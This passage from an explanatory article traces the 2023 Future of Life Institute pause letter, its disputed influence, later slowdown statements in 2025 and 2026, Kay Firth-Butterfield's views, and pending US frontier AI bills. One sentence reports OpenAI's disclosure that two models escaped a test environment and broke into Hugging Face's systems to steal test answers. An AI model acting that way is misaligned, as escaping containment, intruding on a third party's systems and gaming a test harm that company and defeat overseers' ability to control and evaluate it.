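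Ken Holstein, who studies how people interact with computers at Carnegie Mellon University, changed his mind and asked FLI to remove his name a day after he signed, when scientists began debating which demands were best. The copy of the signatory list with Firth-Butterfield's name dates from the first days, so it doesn't show who withdrew later.

### Whether a pause could have worked

The companies did not pause, and in May 2023, two months into the proposed six, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Customers would hardly have noticed a pause, since no company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 during those six months, but it would have interrupted the companies' work on the next generation of models.

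Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. He said he had wanted to make it respectable to talk about the danger. He and Gates therefore expected much the same outcome, but disagreed about whether a demand was worth making when its recipients would refuse.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says the demand was worth making. Six months after the letter, FLI claimed it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act. In *The Pause Letter*, published on the first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) added Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act.

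These events followed the letter, but the letter did not necessarily cause them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years earlier, and ChatGPT alone gave governments plenty of reason to act. When the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned the European Parliament about the risk of extinction from AI in September 2023, she quoted a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety had published in May, rather than the letter.

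The best independent evidence for FLI's claim comes from the European Parliament. In April 2023, twelve members working on the AI Act published an open letter in response to FLI's. They found parts of FLI's letter alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, and they called for a world summit on the subject. So FLI's letter reached people who were writing law, but it is much less clear that the law would have been weaker without it.

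Some signatories were unimpressed with the results. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained in FLI's six-month review that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", with no new laws and no major company open about its training data. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of the gains that Aguirre had listed.

### Later calls to slow down

FLI tried again in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan among the signatories. Stuart Russell said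 it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In practice, the proposal is a ban with conditions for lifting it. It goes further than a six-month pause, though it would not cover ordinary chatbots.

There is no known record of Firth-Butterfield signing the statement or commenting on it. She told the IAPP that the people and their elected governments should decide about superintelligence, which is consistent with the statement's condition of public support. But she did not say whether companies should stop work until the public has decided, which is the statement's main demand.

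Firth-Butterfield could not have signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, because it was for employees of frontier AI companies, and she is not known to have commented on it. The statement has 1,171 signatures on its website, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories fear that once AI systems do most AI research, capabilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Gates's objection in 2023 was similar, but the signatories see this pressure as a reason to start building the technical and political means for a joint slowdown.

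Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Outside experts told Nolan that companies want a neutral body to verify any slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules. Firth-Butterfield's suggestion of compulsory insurance would avoid part of this problem, because it would slow each developer by raising its costs, without requiring a deal between rivals. But a British insurance law would do little about developers in other countries.

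She and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are closer on autonomous weapons. In January 2026, she called for a new Geneva Convention on such weapons. That September, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum co-sponsored by FLI called for negotiations on a binding treaty, according to FLI.

The US Congress has not passed any of the three main bills on frontier AI, Transformer reported on 4 December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has the most in common with the pause letter. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.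 Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, three times as long as the pause FLI wanted.
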